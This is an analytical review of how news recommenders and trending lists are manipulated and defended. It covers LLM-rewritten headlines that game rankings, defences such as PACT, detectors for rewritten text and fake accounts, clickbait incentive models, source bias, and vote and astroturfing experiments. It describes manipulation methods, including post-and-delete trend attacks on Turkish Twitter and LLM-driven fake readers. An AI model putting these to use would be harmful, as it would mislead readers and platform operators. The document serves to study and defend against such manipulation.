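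In the earlier example, the clicked article scored 2 and the others scored 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, for a click loss of 0.57. The standard deviation of these scores is 1, so we can set τ to 1. If the clicked article's rewrite scores 2.6, D₊ is 0.6² = 0.36. If the score of each other article's rewrite differs from the original's by 0.2, D₋ is 0.2² = 0.04. The penalty adds 0.3 × (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.06, so the total loss is 0.63.

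A recommender could avoid the penalty by giving every article the same score, but the click loss would then be high, so training has to balance the two. Chen and colleagues start with a recommender that has already learned from clicks and train it for two more passes through the data. The finished recommender runs as fast as the original.

### Results against LANCE

The attack used a Gemma model to rewrite 300 target headlines, and no Gemma model had contributed to PACT's pool. The table also includes two older methods, score alignment and SheepDog, which Chen and colleagues used for comparison.

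| Defence | NAML: mean rank gain | NRMS: mean rank gain | LSTUR: mean rank gain | Boost success rate (NAML / NRMS / LSTUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,443.6 | 2,274.6 | 958.9 | 0.571 / 0.614 / 0.566 |
| SheepDog, adapted | 713.4 | 1,692.8 | 533.5 | 0.552 / 0.584 / 0.549 |
| Score alignment | 632.0 | 1,758.0 | 565.2 | 0.548 / 0.587 / 0.551 |
| PACT | 204.8 | 1,270.8 | 50.2 | 0.526 / 0.554 / 0.533 |

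PACT removed 86% of the mean gain on NAML and 95% on LSTUR, but only 44% on NRMS. Zhao and colleagues suggest that NRMS is more sensitive to meaning than to style because of how it picks out key words. If so, training on restyled headlines would help it less, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

LANCE's rewrites still succeeded more often than the 50% expected from random movement. The average number of targets in a reader's top 50 fell from 0.134 to 0.095 on NAML, from 0.315 to 0.235 on NRMS and from 0.150 to 0.120 on LSTUR. Part of this drop may be unrelated to the attack, because the defended recommenders may have ranked the targets differently before the attack.

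Only the defended recommenders received the two extra passes of training, which may account for some of the improvement. This does not affect the comparison among the three defences, since the extra training was the same for each.

### Harmless rewrites that lose places

Chen and colleagues treat a lower rank gain as better. But if a recommender ignored wording, a rewritten headline would neither gain nor lose places, so the ideal figure is zero. For plain prompting, the mean gains, calculated from other ranks in the paper, are:

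| Defence | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −98 | 196 | −384 |
| PACT | −310 | 91 | −565 |

On NAML and LSTUR, these headlines already lost places on average, and PACT made them lose more. The cause is unclear, since the penalty discourages losses as much as gains. An extra loss of about 200 places is only 0.5% of the catalogue, but it would affect editors who use a chatbot to polish headlines without trying to influence the ranking. If an operator promises to rank articles by content, demoting them for harmless edits also departs from that promise.

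### Score alignment and SheepDog

Score alignment comes from research on source bias, a ranking model's preference for machine-written text over human-written text with the same content. Like PACT, it penalises score differences between original and rewritten articles. It also rewrites some of the articles in readers' click histories and penalises the resulting changes. It uses one language model, Mistral Small, for all rewrites.

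SheepDog was originally a method for making fake-news detectors less sensitive to style. In Chen and colleagues' adaptation, Mistral Small rewrites each headline in four styles, and training penalises changes in the click probabilities across the whole candidate list. This penalty could miss a preference for rewritten headlines. Suppose the recommender adds 0.5 to the score of every rewritten headline. If all the headlines in a list are rewrites, every score rises equally and the probabilities stay the same, so there is no penalty. An attacker who rewrites only one headline would still get the bonus. PACT would penalise the bonus because it compares each article's score with the score of its own original. Lists that mix rewritten and original headlines would partly reduce this problem, but the experiment did not check whether this problem explains SheepDog's weaker results.

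The variety of PACT's pool seems to matter more than its loss formula. Chen and colleagues retrained PACT with smaller sets of sources but the same number of rewrites per article. The table gives mean rank gain averaged over plain prompting, ATR-2FT and LANCE. The first three rows are calculated from the paper's results for the separate attacks.

| Defence | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
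| None | 854 | 1,420 | 416 |
| SheepDog, adapted | 349 | 1,019 | 115 |
| Score alignment | 282 | 995 | 138 |
| PACT, one prompt source | 372 | 896 | 125 |
| PACT, twelve prompt sources | 238 | 747 | 19 |
| PACT, four trained attacks | 187 | 678 | −54 |
| PACT, all sixteen | 53 | 754 | −198 |

With a single source, PACT did about as well as the two older methods. Training on the four attacks that had been trained on rankings protected better than training on twelve prompts, and on NRMS it gave a lower mean gain than training on the full pool. On LSTUR, training on the twelve prompts brought the mean gain closest to zero, while training on the full pool pushed rewritten headlines down by 198 places on average.

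### Unseen strategies and retrained attacks

Publishers could switch to attacks that PACT was not trained on, so Chen and colleagues removed both LANCE sources from the training pool, retrained PACT and tested it against LANCE. The mean gain rose from 204.8 to 298.5 on NAML, from 1,270.8 to 1,354.2 on NRMS and from 50.2 to 128.4 on LSTUR. Removing the ATR-2FT sources and testing against ATR-2FT had a similar effect. In each case PACT still did better than both older methods.

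This is a modest test of novelty because the pool without LANCE still contained ATR-2FT, which also learns from a recommender how to promote headlines, and every source rewrote English headlines from the same Microsoft dataset.

In another test, the attacker retrained LANCE and ATR-2FT on the defended recommender, which barely changed the results. LANCE's mean gain was 212.7 places on NAML, 1,248.5 on NRMS and 46.8 on LSTUR. On two of the three recommenders, the retrained attack did slightly worse than the original. There may have been little left to exploit on LSTUR, but rewrites still gained more than a thousand places on NRMS. The retrained attack may have been too similar to the original, since it used the same prompts and the same amount of training.

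Chen and colleagues also gave each target only one rewrite. A publisher with a copy of the recommender could generate twenty versions of a headline and publish the one that ranked highest. The reported averages provide little evidence of how well PACT would resist this.

### The cost to ranking quality and to readers' tastes

Chen and colleagues measured how well the recommendations matched readers' clicks before and after the defence, with LANCE's rewrites in place both times. The changes in AUC, nDCG and a third ranking measure ranged from −1.26% to +0.74%. LSTUR improved on every measure, NRMS got worse on every measure, and NAML had mixed results. The figures would probably be similar without an attack, since LANCE rewrote so few articles.

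The largest loss was in NRMS's nDCG over the first five places, which fell from 32.56 to 32.15. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the LANCE attack reduced the same measure on NRMS by 0.029%. An operator who looked only at such scores would conclude that the defence did more harm than the attack.

A more basic objection is that readers have real preferences about style. Suppose a reader mostly clicks on sober headlines, and the recommender scores a sober headline at 1.2 and a sensational version of the same report at 0.6. The difference correctly predicts what this reader will click on, but PACT penalises it just as it would a gain from an attack. PACT keeps the click loss partly so that the recommender can learn from clicks that some readers prefer a certain style.

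Whether the loss of such preferences matters depends on the publicised intent. It would weaken a recommender that promises articles to suit each reader's taste. But a preference for sober or lively wording matters little if the operator promises important news or a range of views, and ignoring it may bring the recommender closer to that purpose.

Ranking quality changed little, which suggests that the loss is small on average, but this does not settle the objection. Perhaps few readers of Microsoft News had strong preferences about style, or PACT left much of the recommenders' sensitivity to style in place. Rankings could also have become much worse for a minority of readers without changing the average much. The experiment did not measure ranking quality separately for readers whose past clicks show a clear taste for one style, which would help test the objection.

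### Detecting rewritten headlines

An operator could instead leave the recommender as it is and look for manipulated text. Zhao and colleagues built a simple detector that does this. The language model GPT-2 calculates how probable each word is, given the words before it, and a small neural network uses these probabilities to label the text as original or rewritten. They trained the detector on 70% of the texts and tested it on the rest.

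The detector works because LANCE's wording is more predictable than that of the original articles. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, fell from 144.3 to 79.6 when LANCE rewrote the titles and abstracts used by NAML. The detector was right more than 70% of the time on these texts. It was less accurate for NRMS and LSTUR, where LANCE rewrites only the headline and the detector has far fewer words to examine.

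Even a detector with 70% accuracy is of little practical use when manipulation is rare. If 1% of 10,000 headlines are manipulated and the detector is right 70% of the time on both kinds, it will correctly flag 70 manipulated headlines and wrongly flag 2,970 genuine ones.

| | Manipulated | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 70 | 2,970 | 3,040 |

Only 70 of the 3,040 alarms, or 2.3%, are correct. An editor who checked 3,040 headlines at random would find about 30 manipulated ones, so the detector helps, but not enough to justify demoting articles automatically. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag only about 0.7% of ordinary headlines, instead of 30%.

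The detector also can't identify a publisher's motive. When Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1, which had not been trained on rankings, rewrite the same articles, its text had a perplexity of 74.6, even lower than LANCE's. A detector that looks for predictable wording would probably flag this text too, although Llama's rewrites lowered the articles' average rank. Such false alarms would become more common as more newsrooms use language models for routine editing.

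### Detecting fake readers

Detectors of fake readers examine behaviour as well as text. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested such a detector on Microsoft's news data. The detector first flags accounts whose clicks closely resemble another account's or that click on an unusual number of unpopular articles. A small language model then checks the titles in each flagged account's history for whether one person would plausibly have clicked on all of them.

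Averaged over six attacks, SemanticShield found 99.44% of the fake readers and wrongly flagged 0.24% of the real ones. Four older detectors found between 34% and 86% and wrongly flagged between 1.7% and 44%. The test was probably small. SemanticShield's detection rate for each attack was either 100% or 98.33%, which suggests that each attack used about 60 fake readers and that the detector missed at most one.

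The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many readers are fake. Li and colleagues set the number of fake readers at 1% of the real ones, at which about 80% of alarms would be correct. The IndirectAD attack is designed to succeed with 0.05%, or 50 fake accounts among 100,000 readers. The detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag 240 real readers, so only about 17% of its alarms would be correct.

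None of the attacks in this test used a language model to imitate an ordinary reader. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, found that two detectors did worst on fake accounts that used a language model this way in shopping data. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that five detectors had trouble identifying coordinated groups of such accounts.

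Accounts that look normal individually may still give themselves away as a group. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, combined three kinds of evidence: which accounts rated which items, what they wrote, and when they were active. Their detector had an F1 score of 0.825 against accounts run by language models, compared with 0.716 for their version of SemanticShield. (F1 combines the share of fake accounts found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

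This comparison may be unfair to SemanticShield. Swarup and colleagues describe it as a detector that compares the text of users' reviews, whereas Li and colleagues' detector examines click histories and item titles. The experiments also used films, products and business reviews. A news reader who only clicks leaves no reviews, so a news service would have to rely on click histories and item titles.

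Some automated accounts have no article to promote. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studies users of *Moltbook*, a social network for AI agents. It warns that agents' activity on human platforms could make it harder for recommenders to learn about people, and suggests identifying these accounts and excluding them from training. On a news service, this might also exclude a reader who has an assistant collect articles every morning.

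Operators can combine detection with more robust training. Myakala and Bura (2025), in *Robust Defense Mechanisms for Agentic News Recommenders*, cleaned the training data, looked for anomalies and used learning methods that tolerate bad data. Together, these raised nDCG over the first ten places by 10.6% under attack. This is useful evidence that the combination works against sabotage that makes recommendations worse for everybody, but weaker evidence that it works against promotion, which barely affects nDCG.

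### What a guarantee would require

In tests, these defences reduce the average effect of known attacks, but none guarantees that a particular rewrite will not raise an article's ranking or that a particular fake reader will have no influence. Such a guarantee would have to cover every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

Such a limit is easy to state for fake readers because an operator can count accounts. *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems* (Alohali, 2026) describes early work on provable limits to the influence of fake profiles in collaborative filtering. One technique, randomised smoothing, repeatedly adds random changes to the data and combines the results, so a small number of false records cannot have much effect.

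Rewritten headlines are harder to cover because a limit on the number of changed words would not separate honest edits from dishonest ones. A publisher can replace every word without changing the facts, or make the story false by changing one number.

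## Theory and simulation of publishers adapting to the ranking

A news feed can drift from its publicised purpose even if nobody creates fake accounts or tampers with the training data. Publishers see which of their articles attract readers and produce more like them. A defence such as PACT offers little protection against this because it compares a rewritten headline with the original. A publisher that has learned what ranks well writes the headline that way from the start, so there is no earlier version to compare.

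### A game between two publishers

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model publishers competing for a place in a feed. Each publisher produces one article and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of clickbait, b. Quality stands for costly work such as checking facts, and clickbait for cheap tricks such as sensational wording. In the simplest version of the model:

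reader's benefit = q − b/t + α

engagement = q + b

publisher's cost = q + γb

Here α is the reader's benefit from an article that took no effort, t is the reader's tolerance for clickbait, and γ is the cost of clickbait relative to quality, which is at least 0 and below 1. A reader who reads nothing gets zero benefit.

The game has three steps:

1. The publishers choose q and b at the same time.
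2. A reader arrives. The platform discards any article with a negative benefit for this reader and shows the one with the highest engagement among the rest.
3. The publisher of that article earns 1. Every publisher pays its costs, including those whose articles the platform did not show.

Quality and clickbait raise engagement equally, but clickbait is cheaper to produce, so publishers add as much of it as the reader will tolerate. After that, they can add more only by improving the article. Higher-quality articles therefore also contain more clickbait, such as sensational headlines.

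Suppose there are two publishers, A and B, with t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0, so clickbait is free. The reader's benefit from an article of quality q with an amount b of clickbait is then q − b + 1, so b can be at most q + 1.

Neither publisher can settle on a fixed quality. If A always chose 0.3, B could choose 0.31 and win every time. A would then choose 0.32, and so on, until winning cost as much as it earned and one of them did better by spending nothing. In the equilibrium, where neither publisher can gain by changing only its own behaviour, both choose a quality at random between 0 and 1. An article of quality q then wins with probability q, so its average earnings equal its cost, q, whatever quality the publisher chooses.

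In one round, A might draw 0.3 and B 0.6:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clickbait | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Engagement | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Reader's benefit | 0 | 0 |
| Publisher's profit | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The platform shows B's article, which is the better one, but its clickbait cancels out everything the reader would have gained from it.

Immorlica and colleagues compare engagement ranking with two alternatives: ranking by quality alone, and choosing at random among the articles with no negative benefit. For this example, their formulas give the following averages:

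| Ranking | Quality of the article shown | Clickbait | Reader's benefit | Profit per publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Random selection gives publishers no reason to make an effort. Even so, Immorlica and colleagues prove that readers are better off under random selection than under engagement ranking whenever all readers have the same tolerance and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, readers get no benefit from either method.

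In the example, a platform that ranks by engagement keeps a promise to show well-researched articles just as well as one that ranks by quality would, but it breaks a promise to show articles worth the reader's time.

### When engagement ranking favours quality

Engagement ranking produces the highest quality when clickbait takes no effort and readers are alike. Quality falls when clickbait takes more effort, because publishers then spend part of their effort on it. In the two-publisher example, raising γ, the effort clickbait takes, from 0 to 0.5 lowers the average quality of the article shown from 0.67 to 0.14.

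Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formula, since publishers would no longer have to spend effort working it out. But the reader's benefit depends on more than quality. In the example with γ = 0.5, having to spend that effort lowers quality, but it also lowers clickbait from 1.67 to 1.06 and raises the reader's benefit slightly, from 0 to 0.08. Publishing the formula would reverse these changes, giving the reader better articles but slightly less benefit.

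The result for quality also changes when readers differ. If some tolerate far more clickbait than others, a publisher has to aim at one group, and the smaller audience justifies less effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with N very different groups in which average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. In a similar case with many groups, engagement ranking produces less engagement than quality ranking, so an operator that cared only about engagement would do better to rank by quality. In some cases with two fairly similar groups, readers do better under engagement ranking than under random selection.

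### Assumptions about readers and platforms

The link between clickbait and quality depends on readers refusing articles that are not worth their time, and in the model they can judge this perfectly before opening an article. Real clickbait often works because readers can't judge an article's quality in advance. If they discover the poor quality only after clicking, and the platform still counts the click, a publisher can add clickbait without improving the article. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that perfect judgement is a simplification. In one version of their model, readers who have a bad experience leave the platform, which would restore some of the pressure for quality, but more slowly.

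The model also assumes that the platform never shows an article with a negative benefit. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) instead models a platform funded by advertising. Its most profitable algorithm recommends some content that viewers would be better off without, because the exposure encourages the creators of that content to produce more. This holds even when the platform has complete information, so the departure from the publicised purpose is the operator's choice, and better information about readers would not remove it.

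Publishers can also adapt by changing what they cover. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies creators who compete for exposure and finds that the variety of what they produce depends strongly on how often the algorithm tries content other than its current best guess (exploration). A recommender could therefore fail to deliver the diverse perspectives it promises because of its exploration setting, even if no publisher uses clickbait.

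### What the Twitter data show

Immorlica and colleagues predicted that quality and clickbait rise together, and checked this with a survey that asked 1,730 Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. They measured clickbait by how angry the post's author seemed to the reader, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the post's number of likes. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

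| Feed | All posts | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| In order of time | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

The correlations are weak, and the lowest is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Likes are also a poor measure of quality. Angry posts may get more likes because people enjoy the anger, which would produce the same correlation even if quality had no role. A survey of posts at one point in time also cannot show whether their authors changed what they wrote in response to the ranking.

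There is some evidence that such rankings reward provocation. In *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bonk (2026) reports that researchers found the algorithm of X (formerly Twitter) favours posts that provoke anger. This supports one step of the argument but does not show how strongly publishers respond.

In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a newsletter writer describes adapting only partly to platform rankings. The writer learned video editing, added moving captions and split screens to hold viewers' attention, and gave up evenings to publish reaction videos quickly, but refuses to use clickbait headlines or make unsourced claims. The writer also complains that platforms often change what they reward without explanation, whereas publishers in the model know the formula. This is one person's experience, but it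 suggests that real publishers learn more slowly than those in the model, and that some limit what they will do for attention.

### Ranking as a selection environment

Publishers can adapt what they publish to a ranking without knowing its formula. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking acts as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone.

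A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly publishers could shift towards what a ranking favours. Suppose one article in five is angry, and the ranking gives an angry article 1.5 times as many readers as a calm one. If publishers produce the two kinds each month in proportion to the total readers each kind had the month before, the angry share rises to 27% after one month and 56% after four, even if no publisher deceives anyone or understands the algorithm.

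Clementson uses this idea to reconcile two experiments that seem to conflict. In the first, researchers changed Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. This altered what people saw, but several political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. A later experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. Both experiments measured effects on people reading the feed, but Clementson's claim is about what is available to read, so a small effect on readers' opinions doesn't contradict it.

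These experiments also do not confirm that publishers adapt to the ranking, because they change the feeds of only some users. Publishers still write for everyone else, and both groups in the experiment receive posts from the same supply. To detect a change in supply, researchers would have to compare what publishers produce before and after a platform changes its ranking, or on platforms that rank differently.

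Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the Facebook study also did not account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm after the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. Part of the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm.

A competing explanation is that readers, rather than the ranking, determine what succeeds. Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* cites research that found people's own choices account for most consumption of extreme content. Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, believes that the largest effect of social media is audience feedback to producers. If so, publishers would learn to provoke readers even on a chronological feed, because they would still see likes and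 comments. Removing engagement ranking would then help less than Clementson's argument suggests, because the ranking strengthens an incentive that would exist without it.

### How a preference for machine-written text can grow

Selection can also favour a trait that readers don't care about, such as when a ranking model has a source bias towards machine-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) relays one hypothesis that the models treat low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign of relevance. Text from language models would then score higher because it tends to be predictable. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes perplexity as only part of the explanation and notes that search methods based on matching words show no consistent preference.

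Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, simulated what happens when a recommender with this bias learns from its own results. They used descriptions of health, beauty and sports products from Amazon and asked four language models to rewrite them, with no instruction to make them more attractive. Four types of recommender then ranked the originals together with the copies. The researchers measured the bias as

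Δ = (H − A) / [(H + A)/2] × 100%

where H is a ranking score, such as nDCG, that counts only human-written items as correct, and A is the same score for the machine-written copies. If H is 0.20 and A is 0.30, Δ is −40%. A negative value means that the recommender prefers the copies.

The simulation has three phases. In the first, the copies appear only among the candidates, and the recommenders already tend to rank them above the originals. In the second, users click on some of the copies. Those copies enter the users' histories and make other machine-written items look like a better match. In the third, the recommenders retrain on these clicks.

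Retraining can make a recommender's bias look like its readers' preference. Suppose, in another invented example, that readers like an article and its machine-written copy equally, but 60% click on whichever comes first and 40% on the other. If the recommender puts the copy first in 70% of lists, the copy gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the clicks. A model trained on this log will predict that readers slightly prefer the copy. If it then puts the copy first in 90% of lists, the copy's share rises to 58%.

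In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, the preference for machine-written items grew at each phase until those items reached the top positions. As their share grew, the recommendations became less accurate. Four mathematical models of user behaviour generated the clicks, so the result depends on how well those models imitate people. Zhou and colleagues propose training the recommender to represent an original and its copy almost identically, a remedy similar to score alignment.

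*Generative Ghost* (2025) reports a similar pattern in video search. Replacing 20% of the real training videos with AI-generated counterparts noticeably increased the bias, and it grew further at 40%, 60% and 80%. Training only on real videos reduced the bias, so an operator that could identify human-made material might be able to interrupt the loop.

### Source bias in news

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, ran a comparable simulation with stories checked by GossipCop, a fact-checking website for celebrity news. They used records of 5,000 Twitter users who had posted, shared or commented on these stories. Each candidate list contained ten real and ten fake stories. When the stories were written by humans, real news generally ranked above fake news. It gradually lost this advantage as machine-written stories entered the candidate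 lists, the users' histories and the training data, and fake stories sometimes ranked above real ones.

The comparison was not quite even. The language models only paraphrased real stories, because freer rewriting could have made them false. They paraphrased fake stories too, but also rewrote them to be more convincing and composed new versions from a title and some facts. Part of the advantage of fake news may therefore come from this more extensive rewriting. A live feed is also unlikely to contain as many fake stories as real ones.

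In the headline experiments on Microsoft's data, language models that had not been trained on rankings did not reliably raise an article's rank, so source bias may not be universal. Text length may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues excluded product descriptions of fewer than 20 words because language models tend to expand short texts and change their meaning, and the average headline is shorter than that. Source bias may be a greater concern for recommenders that process whole articles.

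### Adaptation and attack

Whether a publisher is adapting to the ranking or attacking it depends on what the publisher knows and intends:

| What the publisher does | What it knows about the ranking | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Has a chatbot tidy its headlines | nothing | clearer headlines |
| Writes more of the kind of story that did well last month | its own results | more readers |
| Trains a rewriting model on a recommender's rankings | how wording affects rank | a higher rank, whether or not readers benefit |

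The first publisher may gain from source bias without knowing that it exists. The second is adapting, and the third is attacking. The second can gradually become the third, for example if a newsroom learns that its angriest headlines mislead readers but keeps using them because they rank well. A troll farm on Facebook can study its own results just as a newspaper can.

All three publishers could produce the same headline and affect readers in the same way, but the right remedy depends on which kind of publisher the operator is dealing with. Removing an attacker may solve the problem, but removing a publisher that has merely adapted leaves the same incentive for the next one, so the operator has to change what the ranking rewards. Hron and colleagues suggest using models of creators' behaviour to check for such incentives before launching an algorithm.

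## Live experiments and documented manipulation campaigns

The experiments on headlines and training data used research models and old click logs. Evidence of manipulation on live services comes mainly from researchers who cast votes on randomly chosen items and from campaigns that were later uncovered. The random choice makes the vote experiments better at establishing cause and effect, while the campaigns show what people try when they have something to gain.

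### One extra vote

On a social news site, readers submit links, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. Items with many early votes usually end up with many more. Early votes may influence later ones, or good items may just attract votes throughout. Researchers can separate the two explanations by casting the early votes at random.

In an experiment published in *Science* in August 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave some comments on a major news aggregator an extra up-vote and others an extra down-vote. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News, on a site the researchers could not name for legal reasons. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to vote it up than if the researchers had left it alone, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average.

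Down-votes had no clear effect on the final rating. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers added their own down-votes while others corrected with up-votes, and the two reactions cancelled out. He adds that the team found little sign that the extra votes had merely attracted more generous voters. The same groups of people gave a larger share of up-votes than before, so at least part of the effect was a change in how people judged the comment.

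The effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, asked whether the difference between up-votes and down-votes came from a generally positive mood on this particular site.

The site listed comments by time, so an extra vote did not move a comment up the page, and readers were reacting to the number they saw. On Reddit, votes also affect a post's position. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reported an experiment on Reddit posts, and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) added one on comments.

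From September 2013 to January 2014, a program selected the newest Reddit post every two minutes and randomly assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It cast each vote zero to sixty minutes later. After four days, the program recorded the post's score (up-votes minus down-votes), and the researchers subtracted their own vote. The table compares the average final scores of these posts with those of posts that received no vote from the program.

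| Experiment | Items | After an extra up-vote | After an extra down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, comments | 101,281 | +25% | no clear change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | no clear change | −37.4% |

An up-voted Reddit post was also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, which few posts do. A down-vote did not reduce a post's chance of a very high score.

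The extra up-vote raised the average score by 11% but left the median at 2. Suppose nine out of ten posts end with a score of 2 and the tenth reaches 500. If an early vote lifts only the tenth post, to 557, the average rises by 11% and the median stays the same. Someone who adds a vote to one post will therefore probably see no benefit, but someone who does so for thousands of posts should end up with a few more successes.

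The results for comments are less reliable. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but there were 35,704 up-voted comments and only 28,952 untouched ones. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so comments probably dropped out of the data at different rates across treatments. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 128,316, which counts the 31,830 down-voted comments twice.) Reddit also shows only the top 200 comments by default, so a single down-vote may hide a comment in a long thread. Glenski and Weninger suggest that this caused the large drop.

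They attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility: a higher score moves a post up the page, more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are up-votes. This is plausible, but the experiment recorded scores, not positions on the page. Muchnik and his co-authors found a gain even where votes did not affect the order, so some of the effect on Reddit may also come from readers seeing the score.

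A single vote can matter because few people vote. Glenski and colleagues estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors do. In these experiments, the ranking code worked as designed. The site departed from its purpose only in that readers took the order to reflect other readers' judgement, when part of the order came from a random number generator.

### Later tests

Both experiments are more than a decade old, and Reddit changed how it displays votes in July 2014. The closest recent test took place on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Between June and October 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave new questions zero, one or two anonymous up-votes (*Good Question!*, 2026). Their final sample had 22,856 questions, each from a different user.

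Votes raise a question's rank on Stack Overflow, as they do on Reddit. In an experiment there, untouched questions had about 75 views after four weeks, and up-voted ones had about 12 more. Among questions with no answers beforehand, an up-vote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. A second up-vote made no measurable difference to views or answers. More untouched than up-voted questions disappeared from the sample before the follow-up, mostly through deletion, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

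This supports the idea that one early vote changes how much attention an item receives. It also suggests the effect does not simply grow with each additional vote, although two votes is a small range to test. Programmers looking for unanswered questions may behave differently from people reading the news.

An early signal can also influence later ones for a long time. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey, 2018) studied online beer ratings using a natural experiment, in which chance replaces random assignment by researchers. A beer's first rating still noticeably affected new ratings after 20 or more people had rated it.

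Researchers have also tried to manipulate Reddit with groups of fake accounts. According to Vice, a team with funding from Radio Free Asia easily got posts onto the front page of a forum about computer security. It had more trouble on the much busier world news forum, but could still push posts down there, in one case from a score of 70 to 30. The researchers later apologised. The results Vice excerpts include no comparison with untouched posts, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the random votes. They are consistent with fake readers having less influence as the number of real readers grows.

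### Fake trends on Turkish Twitter

Twitter (now X) shows users a list of trending keywords. The list ranks topics rather than articles, but news organisations and readers use it to find out what people are talking about. Twitter said the list showed what was currently popular. That claim is specific enough to test, because it is false if almost nobody is discussing a listed keyword.

Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, found that attackers had been putting such keywords on the Turkish list since 2015. ("Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support.) The attackers posted the same keyword from many accounts at about the same time, surrounded it with random dictionary words, and deleted the posts within minutes. The algorithm counted the posts but ignored the deletions. By the time users saw the keyword on the list, the posts that had put it there were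 usually gone.

Turkish journalists had already reported that agencies were selling places on the list. To see how the system worked, the researchers created an account and signed it up for a free-follower scheme that collected passwords. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets without their involvement. They then looked for the same pattern in a public archive that contained 1% of all tweets and also recorded deletions.

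They found that attackers used at least 108,000 accounts to promote 19,485 keywords between June 2015 and September 2019. To measure the effect on the ranking, they recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes from mid-June to the end of August 2019.

| | Attacked trends | Other trends |
|---|---|---|
| Place on first entering the list | mostly the top five | spread over all fifty places |
| Median age of the keyword's posts when it entered the list | about 5 minutes | 63 minutes |
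| Typical time on the list | 105 minutes | 60 minutes (top-ten trends only) |

On an average day, 47.5% of the keywords that reached the Turkish top five came from these attacks. The share peaked at 68.4%, apparently on 19 June 2019, four days before Istanbul's repeat mayoral election (the paper gives the date of the peak inconsistently). Attacked keywords also made up 19.7% of those reaching the worldwide top ten.

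The attacks probably caused the trends. The table alone would not prove this, because attackers might have picked topics that were already rising, but the archive makes that unlikely. For about 91% of the attacked trends, posts that the attacking accounts later deleted made up at least half of all discussion of the keyword before it entered the list. Elmas and colleagues could argue that the attack had boosted an existing trend in only 3.7% of cases.

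A small number of accounts could be enough to manipulate a trends list. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) describes a keyword that translates as "Elon Musk ruined Twitter". About 200 accounts posted it within one minute, and it reached first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide. The 2019 study put the number of active Turkish users at 11.8 million, so 200 accounts would be fewer than one in 50,000. By comparison, IndirectAD, which attacks personalised recommendations, is designed to need one fake account per 2,000 users. A trends list is probably easier to manipulate because it responds to sudden bursts of activity, which a few hundred accounts can produce.

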